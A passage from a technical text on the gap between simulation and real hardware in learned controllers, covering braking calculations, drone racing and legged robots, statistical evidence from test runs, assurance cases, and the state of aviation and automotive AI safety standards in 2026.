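In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for three separate delays: from an obstruction coming into view to the system recognising it, from recognition to the driver alert, and from the alert to the system disengaging. It also requests material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The Chinese outlet 快科技, citing Electrek, reports in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) that Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face daily fines. According to the same report, NHTSA is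 also examining a 2024 change that turned the alert for degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed its sound. That change could make drivers slower to respond, even if the software's delays stayed the same.

In July 2026 the engineering analysis was still open, and NHTSA called the defect "alleged". The nine crashes can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because NHTSA started its investigation from crashes and has not published how often the software detected degraded cameras in time. Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

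Fault detection still lacks a proven upper limit on the delay between the start of a failure and the alarm. The limit would have to hold for failures that are not in the calibration data, with few enough false alarms for everyday use.

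## Moving from simulation to the real system

The 62-metre gap assumes that full braking slows the vehicle by 5 m/s². Suppose that figure came from a simulator and the real brakes deliver only 4. An adverse acceleration of 1 m/s² then leaves 3 m/s² for slowing down, and from 20 m/s the vehicle needs

$$\frac{20^2}{2 \times (4 - 1)} + 2 + 20 \times 0.5 = 66.7 + 2 + 10 = 78.7 \text{ metres}$$

If the vehicle keeps only 62 metres, the camera's error and the monitor's delay use up 12 of them, and it starts braking 50 metres from the obstacle. It hits the obstacle at

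$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 3 \times 50} = 10 \text{ m/s}$$

This vehicle's problem is caused by the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and on hardware. Nothing on the vehicle has broken, and its policy, filter and monitor may all have passed their simulated tests.

Engineers still train controllers in simulation because training on hardware is slow and dangerous. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) note that reinforcement learning on a real robot typically takes weeks or months of running time, during which the controller may behave chaotically. Their simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and no training session took more than 11 hours on a personal computer.

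### Where the gap comes from

Simulators handle rigid parts moving through free space fairly well, but contact is harder to simulate. In *RMA*, a study of a walking robot, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) attribute part of the gap between simulation and reality to contact forces and surfaces that give way underfoot. For a car, the equivalent is the grip between tyre and road, which limits how hard the car can brake.

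Actuators add further errors. A command to a robot's joint passes through several layers of software, a low-level controller, a motor, gears and sometimes a spring before it becomes a force. Hwangbo and colleagues could describe their robot's rigid links with standard equations, but found this chain nearly impossible to model accurately. Delay is part of the difficulty. In the one-variable loop, two steps of delay make the factor −0.7 unstable, so a controller can work in a simulator that leaves out the delay and still fail on the real plant.

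Simulated sensors are often more accurate than real ones. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) trained a racing drone's controller in a simulator that did not accurately model the errors in the drone's camera-based position estimate. The simulator predicted completion times closely but crash rates less accurately.

The real drone also reached states that the simulator never produced. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer to its limit of 16 times gravity, where its readings were sometimes wildly wrong, and this caused several crashes. Under high thrust, the camera cable bent and touched other electronics, corrupting between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. Adjusting the simulator's parameters would not have revealed either fault, because the simulator did not model the cable or the accelerometer's limit.

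### Fitting the simulator to the plant

The simplest remedy is system identification, which means measuring the plant and adjusting the simulator until the two agree. Suppose the simulator predicts that the vehicle will stop from 20 m/s in 40 metres on a level road, but the real vehicle takes 50 metres in a test. The engineer can lower the simulated braking to $400/(2 \times 50) = 4$ m/s² so that the simulator matches the measured distance.

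The same test is equally consistent with brakes that deliver the full 5 m/s² but respond half a second late. The two explanations give different stopping distances at other speeds:

| Speed | Brakes of 4 m/s², no delay | Brakes of 5 m/s², half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 112.5 m | 105 m |

If the true cause is delay, a simulator with weakened brakes underestimates the stopping distance at 10 m/s. The engineer therefore has to test at several speeds, and the simulator needs settings for both delay and braking strength.

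Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, tested this kind of fitting on a humanoid robot with 23 joints, using a second simulator in place of the real robot so they could compare methods without breaking hardware. They fitted the robot's centre of mass, base mass and joint-controller gains. When they replayed the same commands for one second, fitting reduced the average error in the positions of the robot's body parts only from 80.8 to 77.6 millimetres. Fitting has failed when the error keeps growing with the length of the replay, or when each new test gives different best values.

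A small drone in free flight is an easier case because it touches nothing. In a tutorial for the Learning for Dynamics and Control Conference (L4DC 2026), researchers present Crazyflow, a drone simulator. They claim that it can train policies in under a second and is accurate enough for those policies to transfer to a real drone without the randomisation described below.

Sensors also need to be calibrated repeatedly. The drone used by Bahnam and colleagues had a flexible camera mount that could shift after a crash or a repair. When this happened, the team flew the track with one of its safer networks and adjusted the assumed camera angles until the predicted gate outlines overlapped those in the images. In a test on real race data, this method started with every angle two degrees off and brought them to within about one degree of a conventional calibration.

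### Learning an actuator model

When engineers can't write equations for part of the plant, they can train a network to model that part and use it in the simulator. Hwangbo and colleagues did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, each driven through a spring. Their network takes a joint's current position error and speed, along with their values 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier, and predicts the joint's torque. The past values let it account for delays and for quantities that no sensor measures.

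To collect training data, the team moved the robot's feet along sine waves of 1 to 25 cycles per second and pushed the robot by hand. This produced over a million samples in less than four minutes. On held-out data, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an idealised actuator model that produces any torque instantly. The joints can produce up to 40 newton-metres.

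The team trained one walking policy with each actuator model, using the same procedure. With the idealised model, the robot fell before completing a step. It also fell with a conventional physical model that the team had spent more than a week tuning. With the learned model, it followed joystick commands for five minutes without failing. A faster policy reached 1.5 m/s, which was 25% faster than the robot's previous record and close to the 1.58 m/s it reached in simulation.

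A learned actuator model is subject to distribution shift like any other network. Its error rose to 0.97 newton-metres on data from the trained walking policies, which moved the joints differently from the sine waves. This was still far below the idealised model's error, but a larger rise would be a sign of failure. Engineers should therefore check the model again on data from each new policy. Another sign of failure is unnatural oscillation during training, which the team saw when its data covered too few frequencies. The method also models each actuator separately, which Hwangbo and colleagues warn may not work for hydraulic actuators that share a pressure supply.

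### Randomising the simulator's parameters

Some quantities are too uncertain or variable to fit. Hwangbo and colleagues expected errors of up to 20% in the robot's inertial properties because its design drawings left out cables and electronics, so they trained on 30 versions of the robot, with masses varied by up to 15% and centres of mass by up to 2 centimetres. The resulting policies worked for more than three months without modification, through changes including about 2 kilograms of added weight and a drive with a spring three times stiffer.

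This is domain randomisation. Training looks for a single policy $\pi$ that does well on average over many simulated plants:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\,[\,J(\pi, p)\,]$$

Here $p$ is a set of simulator parameters, $P$ is the distribution the designer draws them from, and $J$ is the reward the policy earns on the plant simulated with those parameters. The designer hopes the real plant behaves like one of the simulated ones.

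A wide distribution can make the policy cautious, because one policy has to suit every plant in it. Suppose the designer varies the vehicle's braking between 2 and 5 m/s² and penalises collisions heavily. From 20 m/s, a vehicle with the strongest brakes needs a gap of 52 metres, including 12 for camera error and delay. One with the weakest needs 112. If the policy has no information about the vehicle's brakes, it must always keep 112 metres at that speed. If the camera's range is only 62 metres, the vehicle has to slow to 14.5 m/s. With a milder penalty, the policy may instead drive faster and accept collisions on vehicles with the weakest brakes, because doing so can earn a higher average reward.

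Bahnam and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff between speed and reliability on their drone. Their fastest network, trained with some parameters varied by as little as 15%, completed two laps in 16.56 seconds. Their most reliable network, trained with most parameters varied by 50%, had a best time of about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88% of 43 flights. The rewards also differed between networks, so randomisation explains only part of the difference.

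Randomisation also protects only against changes in the quantities the designer varies. With an immediate measurement, the factor −0.7 keeps the one-variable loop stable for any growth factor from 1.0 up to 1.7. A policy with this factor could therefore pass every simulated test with growth factors from 1.0 to 1.5, but fail on the real system at the nominal 1.2 if the measurement arrives two steps late.

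The drone shows the same limit. In simulation, with every parameter varied by 30%, all of the team's networks succeeded in about 90% of runs. On the fastest real lap, the drone flew stably even though the forces and motor speeds at times went beyond that 30% range, so randomisation gave some protection outside it. But the network that won the time trial crashed in two of its seven flights, both times because the accelerometer saturated, which the randomisation did not cover. A designer should suspect the method when the hardware crashes more often than in simulation, or when widening the ranges keeps making the policy slower.

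### Inferring the conditions during operation

A policy can be less cautious if it can identify the plant it is controlling. Kumar and colleagues' rapid motor adaptation trains this ability in simulation. An encoder compresses 17 numbers describing the simulated conditions, including friction, payload and motor strength, into eight, which a walking policy receives as input. A second network then learns to estimate those eight from the last half second of the robot's states and actions, since ice or a heavy load changes how the robot moves. On the real robot, the policy uses these estimates because the original 17 numbers are available only in simulation.

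During this second stage, the estimating network's output drives the simulated robot, so the network trains on data that include the effects of its own mistakes, as in DAgger.

The eight numbers don't have to identify the true conditions. Half a second of full braking slows the example vehicle by 1.5 m/s if its brakes deliver 4 m/s² and the adverse acceleration is 1 m/s². Healthy brakes on a road twice as steep would slow it by the same amount. A policy doesn't need to tell these cases apart, because both require the same gap.

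Kumar and colleagues tested the method on a 12-kilogram four-legged robot without training or calibrating it on hardware. The robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without a failure in any trial. It succeeded in 70% of trials walking down steps on a hiking trail and 80% of trials crossing piles of cement and pebbles. Training had included uneven ground but not stairs or ground that sinks. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless say that training should cover the situations the robot will encounter.

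This approach needs time and motion that reveals what it is estimating. As in fault detection, weak brakes don't show until the vehicle brakes, so the vehicle still needs the larger following distance unless it has tested its brakes firmly beforehand. Estimates that settle at the edge of the training range, or keep jumping while conditions stay the same, suggest that the real plant is unlike the simulated ones. Unlike Neural-Fly, rapid motor adaptation has no stability proof.

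### Correcting the simulator with real data

If a policy already works moderately well on hardware, engineers can use its recorded runs to correct the simulator. Gao and colleagues train a network, $\pi^\Delta$, that adjusts each action before it enters the simulator:

$$s_{t+1} = f^{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^\Delta(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the robot's state, $a$ is the policy's action and $f^{\text{sim}}$ is the original simulator. Training rewards corrections that make the simulated robot reach the state the real one reached. For example, if the real brakes deliver 4 m/s² for a command of 5, the network learns to weaken the simulated command by a fifth. The team then freezes this network and retrains the policy in the corrected simulator. In the braking example, the policy would learn to brake earlier. The retrained policy runs on the real robot without the correction.

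Correcting the action worked better than correcting the simulator's predicted next state. The table shows the average position error, in millimetres, when the team replayed the second simulator's commands in the first simulator.

| Length of replay | No correction | Fitted parameters | Next state corrected | Action corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 19.5 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 19.9 |
| 0.5 seconds | 33.3 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 26.8 |
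| 1 second | 80.8 | 77.6 | 68.1 | 37.9 |

The model that corrected the next state overfitted its data, and its errors built up over time. Policies retrained with it completed only two thirds of the hardest movements in the second simulator, while those retrained with corrected actions completed them all. The main sign of failure is a correction that works on recorded movements but makes new ones worse.

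On the real humanoid, retraining reduced the tracking error of a kick from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres. For a balancing movement that was not in the correction data, it reduced the error from 159 to 112. The real-world tests compared the retrained policy only with the uncorrected one, so its advantage over parameter fitting was shown only in simulation.

Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recordings of real movements. Motors overheated and two robots broke during data collection, so the team corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings. An action correction also cannot imitate a force that the robot's actuators could not produce, such as a sideways shove.

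### Autonomous racing

Racing is a demanding public test of these methods. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, which in 2022 became the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. The team trained Swift's policy in simulation, then flew it on the real track while measuring its position with an external motion-capture system. They used the flight data to model the errors in Swift's perception and dynamics, added these models to the simulator and continued training there.

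Swift won 15 of its 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second faster than the best human time. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because it was slower. Swift therefore lost nearly a third of its races to collisions, a rate that is acceptable in a sport but would be too high for a delivery service.

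Swift's corrections applied to one track and its surroundings. Kaufmann and colleagues say Swift can fail if the surroundings look different from how they did in training, for example under different lighting. Human pilots cope with such changes. They can also keep flying after a crash if the drone still works, which Swift was not trained to do. Swift also had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind.

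In the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League's April 2025 drone competition, teams lacked some of Swift's advantages. They could not use motion capture at any stage, and each drone had only one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes this sensor restriction as intentional. Bahnam and colleagues' drone won both the time trial and the knockout tournament against human pilots, reaching 28 m/s. Peak speeds on Swift's track were about 22 m/s.

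The organisers' results list no finishing time for any of the drone's three human opponents, or for the drone in the final, so the tournament rewarded staying in the air as well as speed. In a separate race with four autonomous drones, the same drone flew into another team's drone because it could not detect other aircraft, and it finished third.

Between heats, the team could fix faults that its simulator had missed. When the accelerometer saturated, the revised software used accelerations predicted by a model of the drone and relied more on the camera. The network that had crashed twice was successful in all three later flights. It took real crashes to reveal the fault, and developers of an aircraft that carries passengers would have to find such a fault some other way.

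Autonomous cars started further behind human drivers. A2RL's first car event, in April 2024, brought eight teams to Abu Dhabi's Formula 1 circuit. According to *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026), every session began on cold tyres and teams were not allowed to touch the cars, so the software had to handle grip that changed as the tyres warmed. The best autonomous laps were 10 seconds slower than those of the professional driver Daniil Kvyat. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that both lap times and racing improved drastically in the second season.

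### Measuring the gap and adding it to the proof

None of these methods removes the gap completely, so a safety proof has to allow for what remains. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure it directly. They put the real system in a randomly chosen state, apply a random action, and compare the state it reaches with the model's prediction. After $N$ such tests, they take the largest difference as the bound $\Lambda$. For any chosen $\epsilon$, a new test from the same distribution stays within $\Lambda$ with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, and the confidence in that statement is

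$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^N$$

The formula holds because $\Lambda$ can be too small only if all $N$ tests miss the largest $\epsilon$ fraction of differences, which happens with a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$.

For the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, 600 tests gave a bound of $\Lambda = 0.198$, which covers 99.5% of the differences between simulation and the real system with 95% confidence. A check against 2,400 tests was consistent with this bound. Because $\Lambda$ combines errors in position and heading, it does not show which is larger. For a four-legged robot, 100 tests gave a bound that covers 97% of the differences.

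The bound then enters the model as a disturbance:

$$x_{k+1} = \hat f(x_k, u_k) + d_k, \qquad \|d_k\| \le \Lambda$$

Akella and colleagues tested controllers on this model in simulation until they found ones that avoided obstacles and reached the goal with a probability of at least 99%, at 95% confidence. They then ran these controllers on hardware without further tuning. All 40 runs on the wheeled robots and all ten on the four-legged robot succeeded. So few runs cannot rule out occasional failures, although statistical methods can combine hardware runs with simulated trials.

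The guarantee is weak over a whole task because the 99.5% applies to a single step. If the steps were independent, the chance of staying within the bound for all 200 steps allowed in each simulated task would be only $0.995^{200}$, or 37%. Guaranteeing 99% for a whole task would take about 60,000 tests instead of 600. The simulation also draws a new random disturbance at each step, so the errors partly cancel. Weak brakes would always cause errors in the same direction, and a worst-case proof would have to allow for that.

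The bound also does not carry over to new conditions. An earlier study of walking robots, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), found that its measure of the gap differed between environments, so a value measured on a laboratory floor may be too small for gravel. A new controller can also take the plant to states that the tests rarely covered.

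The model predicts that the vehicle will decelerate at 5 m/s² under full braking, but the test shows 4 m/s². Adding this shortfall of 1 m/s² to the adverse acceleration already allowed for raises the disturbance bound to 2 m/s², which gives the same 78.7 metres as before. A constant allowance is too cautious during gentle braking, when the shortfall is smaller. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) aims to certify transfer by using functions that describe the gap between the simulation and the real system.

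When the measured gap exceeds the bound in a proof, the proof remains correct for the model but no longer covers the machine, and the engineer has to redo it with the larger bound. Suppose hardware tests of the one-variable loop show disturbances of up to 0.16 instead of 0.1. The bound on the final deviation then rises from 0.2 to $0.16/0.5 = 0.32$. The controller still meets a requirement of 0.5 but would need a redesign to meet one of 0.25. With an actuator limit of 0.3, the largest deviation the controller can hold also falls from 1 to 0.7, so a safety filter built for ±1 would accept states from which its backup can't recover.

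The designer can have the vehicle stay 78.7 metres from obstacles, slow it to 17.5 m/s and have it stay 62 metres away, or fit better brakes. Nobody should test the vehicle against a real obstacle until one of these changes is in place.

Nobody has yet found a method that bounds the sim-to-real gap over a whole task rather than a single step, covers conditions in which the hardware has not run, and requires few enough tests to be practical when a failed test could destroy the machine.

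## Judging the evidence from tests, flight trials and approval rules

Suppose the maker fits better brakes, and hardware tests now show the 5 m/s² deceleration that the 62-metre gap is based on. An outsider, such as a regulator or a fleet buyer, then has to decide whether to accept the vehicle. The maker will offer a mathematical proof about the closed loop, millions of simulated stops, a few hundred real ones and a statement that the design follows a published standard. All of this evidence can be sound and still not cover the vehicle that goes on the road.

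### What a run without failures shows

If a vehicle fails in a fraction $p$ of its stops, and the stops are independent of each other, the chance that it completes $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For a vehicle that fails once in 100 stops,

$$0.99^{300} = 0.049$$

so it would pass a test of 300 stops less than 5% of the time, and a worse vehicle would pass even less often. Statisticians say that 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The test needs about $3/p$ trials, so a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000.

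A test that allows one failure needs 473 stops to support the same 1%, and the maker has to choose that plan before testing starts. If engineers fix the fault instead, they have changed the vehicle, so strictly the count restarts.

The 1% is also an average over the conditions in the test. Suppose 15 of the 300 stops took place at night. Those 15 successes support only the claim that the failure rate at night is below 18%, and this is the figure a company planning night deliveries needs. The stops may also not be independent. If all 300 took place on one afternoon on one road, they shared the same light, surface and tyre temperature, so they amount to little more than one trial for any fault that depends on those conditions.

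### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

For large airliners, regulators expect a catastrophic failure less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, showing this directly would take

$$\frac{3}{10^{-9}} = 3 \text{ billion hours}$$

without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, did the equivalent calculation for cars. The US has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so showing that driverless cars even match human drivers would take some 300 million miles without a death. Depending on the claim being tested, they estimated that hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles were needed, which the fleets of the time would have taken tens or hundreds of years to drive. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide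 enough evidence. Driverless taxis now collect miles in paid service, but only after someone has approved their release.

One objection is that this calculation ignores everything about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list by a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock, argues that developers always take precautions that justify some confidence in a vehicle before it is driven, and that the useful question is how far driving raises that confidence. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

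Trials are better at exposing gross errors in a safety argument than errors that rarely cause failures. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the proof's assumptions hold for the braking vehicle, in which case it practically never fails. If an assumption is wrong and makes 1% of stops fail, 300 clean stops reduce the reviewer's doubt from 10% to about 0.5%. If the wrong assumption makes only 0.1% of stops fail, the same 300 stops reduce the doubt only to 7.6%.

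### Rare-event sampling

Simulation can supply far more trials, but ordinary simulated stops rarely end in a collision. Suppose the adverse acceleration in each stop follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s², and the vehicle hits the obstacle whenever that acceleration exceeds 1 m/s². About one stop in 32,000 then ends in a collision. Estimating that rate to within roughly 10% would take about 3.2 million simulated stops.

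Importance sampling, the most common form of rare-event sampling, gets there sooner by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, \frac{r(x_i)}{s(x_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, $r(x)$ is the real probability density of condition $x$, and $s(x)$ is the density that the simulation draws from. If the engineers centre the bell curve on 1 m/s² instead of zero, half the runs end in a collision, but a collision at exactly 1 m/s² counts as only about 1/3,000. About 450 runs now give the same precision as 3.2 million did.

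The estimate is only as accurate as $r(x)$. If the true standard deviation is 0.3 m/s² instead of 0.25, the vehicle crashes once in 2,300 stops, more than 13 times as often as estimated. Two or three dozen recorded stops are too few to distinguish reliably between those two values.

The engineers also have to know which conditions are dangerous. Suppose low sun blinds both the camera and its monitor in one stop out of 10,000. The 450 runs oversample steep roads but still draw low sun at its ordinary rate, so they will most likely include no such stops, and the estimate will leave out the larger of the two risks. The simulator must also reproduce the failure. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that researchers have used importance sampling to quantify statistical confidence in a self-driving policy's safety,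 but warn that the real mixture of environments is hard to model and that errors in the model can bias the guarantee.

### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues correct the simulator with real trials. Their method, SureSim, draws test conditions at random, runs all of them in simulation, and repeats a random few on hardware. In its simplest version the estimate of average performance is

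$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{simulated}} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{paired}} (Y_i - f_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the simulated score, $Y_i$ is the real score under the same conditions, $N$ is the number of additional simulations and $n$ is the number of pairs. Suppose the braking vehicle succeeds in 99% of 10,000 simulated stops. In 100 paired stops, it succeeds 98 times in simulation and 93 times on the road. The simulator is too optimistic by five percentage points, so the estimate is 94%.

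In the hardware test, a robot arm picked up toy kitchen items and put them down elsewhere, with partial credit for a successful grasp. For one learned policy, 60 real trials alone gave a 90% confidence interval 0.187 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 700 simulations narrowed the interval to 0.16. The method reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over a quarter for this policy and by over a fifth for a second, more general one.

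The saving depends on how well simulated scores predict real ones. The correlation was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second. When Badithela and colleagues dropped one starting position from the second policy's test, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation brought no benefit. The interval did not become falsely narrow, which is an important strength of the method. A rival technique can give tight intervals, but in the team's checks those intervals could contain the true average less often as more simulations were added.

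SureSim's guarantee assumes that the simulated and real conditions come from the same distribution. This held only approximately in the experiment, because the extra simulated objects came from a separate library that the team filtered to resemble the real ones. The method also estimates average performance, not the rate of rare accidents. If 60 paired trials all succeed both in simulation and on hardware, the simulator could still be wrong in nearly 5% of cases at 95% confidence, and running more simulations would not lower that figure.

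### Trials in stages: the AI-flown F-16s

When a failure could kill someone, engineers increase the risk in steps. The US military has done this with F-16 fighters flown by AI agents. The first was the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind modified F-16. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that in May 2024 the X-62A carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet.

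The second step, called VENOM, converts standard F-16s into testbeds. According to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), an Air Force account, simulation began in 2024, and months of ground tests followed. Flights in June 2026 checked that the modified aircraft worked properly, and an agent first took control in July. This order helps with diagnosis because the agent could not have caused any problems seen in June.

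A pilot sits in the cockpit throughout and can change between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA (2026) adds that the team automated the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, so much of the existing evidence about that software should still apply. In August 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the X-62A had used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position to intercept a T-38 jet. That test included real sensor error, which a test with exact target positions would leave out.

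These flights show that an agent trained or developed largely on the ground can control a real fighter in the conditions flown, but they provide much weaker evidence of how often it fails. DARPA gives no count of flights, pilot takeovers or failures. Even an accident-free record would not show how often the agent fails, because the pilot can correct its errors. If 300 flights ended without an accident and the pilot caught nine out of ten dangerous errors, the record would support an accident rate below 1% per flight for the agent and pilot together, but only a dangerous-error rate below 10% for the agent alone.

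The trials provide even less evidence about the safeguard, because the pilot never has to rescue the aircraft if the agent never makes a dangerous error. At 550 miles per hour, an aircraft travels nearly 500 metres in the two seconds a pilot might need to notice a problem and react. To find out whether a rescue would succeed, testers have to inject faults at a safe height and distance and time the whole recovery.

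DARPA expects the work to contribute to uncrewed aircraft. Those aircraft will have no pilot to take over, so their makers cannot rely on the combined record of the system and its pilot. They need separate evidence for whatever replaces the pilot.

### The assurance case

No single test covers all of this, so safety engineers assemble an assurance case, a written argument that breaks one overall claim into smaller ones and ties each to its evidence and assumptions. For the braking vehicle, the overall claim could be that it stops before any stationary obstacle from 20 m/s. Part of the case would look like this:

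| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres is enough to stop | Stopping-distance proof | The plant model is right | A change in brakes, load or permitted slope |
| The brakes deliver 5 m/s² | Hardware stops with worn pads and a full load | Maintenance keeps wear within the tested range | New brakes or tyres |
| The camera's error is at most 2 metres | 99 recorded stops | Stops in service resemble the recorded ones | A retrained network, a new camera or a new braking rule |
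| The monitor detects a camera failure within 0.5 seconds | Deliberately injected faults | Real failures resemble the injected ones | A retrained network or monitor |

The weakest part of this argument is the 2-metre limit, which the recorded stops support with a probability of only 95%. The case as a whole therefore cannot support a higher probability, however exact the stopping-distance proof is. Many of the larger errors would cause no collision, but the maker would need further evidence to claim this.

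The last column matters most after an update. If the maker retrains the camera network, the brake tests remain valid, but the camera's error limit, the monitor's delay and the 300 complete stops all need new evidence. A new braking rule also requires new evidence for the camera's error limit, even though the change appears to affect only the controller. Developers who list dependencies only by software module will miss this.

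### The rules as they stand in October 2026

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing *ARP6983/ED-324*, which is meant to become the main aviation standard for machine-learning components, and it is late. Committee slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

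According to the slides, the first issue will cover only models that engineers train by supervised learning and then freeze. This excludes policies trained by reinforcement learning and anything that learns in flight. The issue also stops at assurance level C, so it won't cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, which require levels A and B. The committee intends to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, and EUROCAE expects a study of what that would require in June 2027.

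The draft calls for requirements on performance, data and process, and the slides equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Specifying a component this way is sensible if the thresholds come from an analysis of the whole control loop and include a limit on delay.

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, from ASTM, another standards body, takes the opposite approach and covers the safeguards around a component. ASTM lists it as active. It covers run-time assurance for a "complex function", which can be any component not developed to accepted aviation practice, including a neural network. The designer must surround this function with a safety monitor, a switch, at least one recovery function and an input manager that checks incoming data. Each of these must meet the level of assurance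 that the system's safety assessment requires.

The designer must also calculate where this protection works. If $D_M$ is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and $D_{RF}$ the set in which some recovery function can keep the system safe, the coverage is

$$D_{RTA} = D_{RF} \cap D_M$$

and the system may operate only inside it. For the braking vehicle, a foggy road where the brakes would work but the monitor would not is outside the coverage. Another requirement is to quantify every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery. The recovery function may accept only data that the input manager has checked, which rules out feeding it a camera network's raw output.

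F3269 is a voluntary standard written mainly for uncrewed aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explain the reasoning behind its revision, include an engineer from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Even so, complying with the standard does not by itself permit an aircraft to fly, because a certifying authority still has to accept it for that aircraft.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is closest to binding rules. Its concept papers offer guidance to applicants, and the second issue, published in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, open for comment until 12 August, that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. Formal rulemaking started in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that EASA presents as a response to the EU's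 Artificial Intelligence Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had yet to respond to comments on that proposal in September 2026, and a second proposal is planned to adapt it to individual areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) set out its approach in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators. An applicant has to state what the system is for and where it may operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and explain how it will detect drift and unexpected behaviour in service. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. This applies directly to any plan that relies on a pilot with a switch.

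For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It extends the existing standards on faults (ISO 26262) and on harm without a fault (ISO 21448) to AI components. It also calls for an assurance argument about the AI system, supported by safety requirements, suitable data, testing and monitoring in service. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full ISO standard.

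### Approving the learned part or its enclosure

Approval of the learned part depends on how well the network does its job across the operating conditions, and the National Academies' call for verified accuracy applies here. Approval of the enclosure depends instead on whether a bad action can get past the monitor and the backup.

The enclosure makes very low failure rates easier to argue for. Suppose the policy needs the backup at most once in 1,000 hours, and the backup fails at most once in a million activations. If these failures are independent, the system fails at most once in a billion hours. Engineers could support the first figure with 3,000 hours of operation and the second with 3 million activations, most of them on a test bench or in simulation. That is still a lot of testing, but it would not take 340 years.

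The system's safety depends on the policy and its backup failing independently. If one in 10,000 of the policy's failures has a cause that also disables the backup, such as glare in a camera they share, the system fails once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often.

Enclosure is also meant to make updates easier. ASTM designed F3269 so that developers can upgrade the learned function after certification with little change to the approval. But if an upgraded policy needs rescuing every 10 hours instead of every 1,000, the same approved backup now lets the system fail once in 10 million hours. An approval that permits upgrades should therefore cap the rescue rate and require the operator to report the actual rate. Under F3269, designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for a poor design.

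Approving the monitor and backup around a learned policy is a more convincing route than approving the policy itself, because the standard for learned components will not cover reinforcement learning for some time. If the monitor or backup relies on a neural network to process camera images, that network needs separate approval.

### Questions for a reviewer

- How many versions did you test before this one? A policy that fails in 1% of trials has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 of them. If a team tests 20 such policies, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a perfect record to show.
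- Which trials did you cancel or exclude? If the team stays at home on gusty days, the record will be clean and the gusts will still be within the operating limits.
- How many trials took place in the worst conditions you permit? A good average can consist almost entirely of easy cases.
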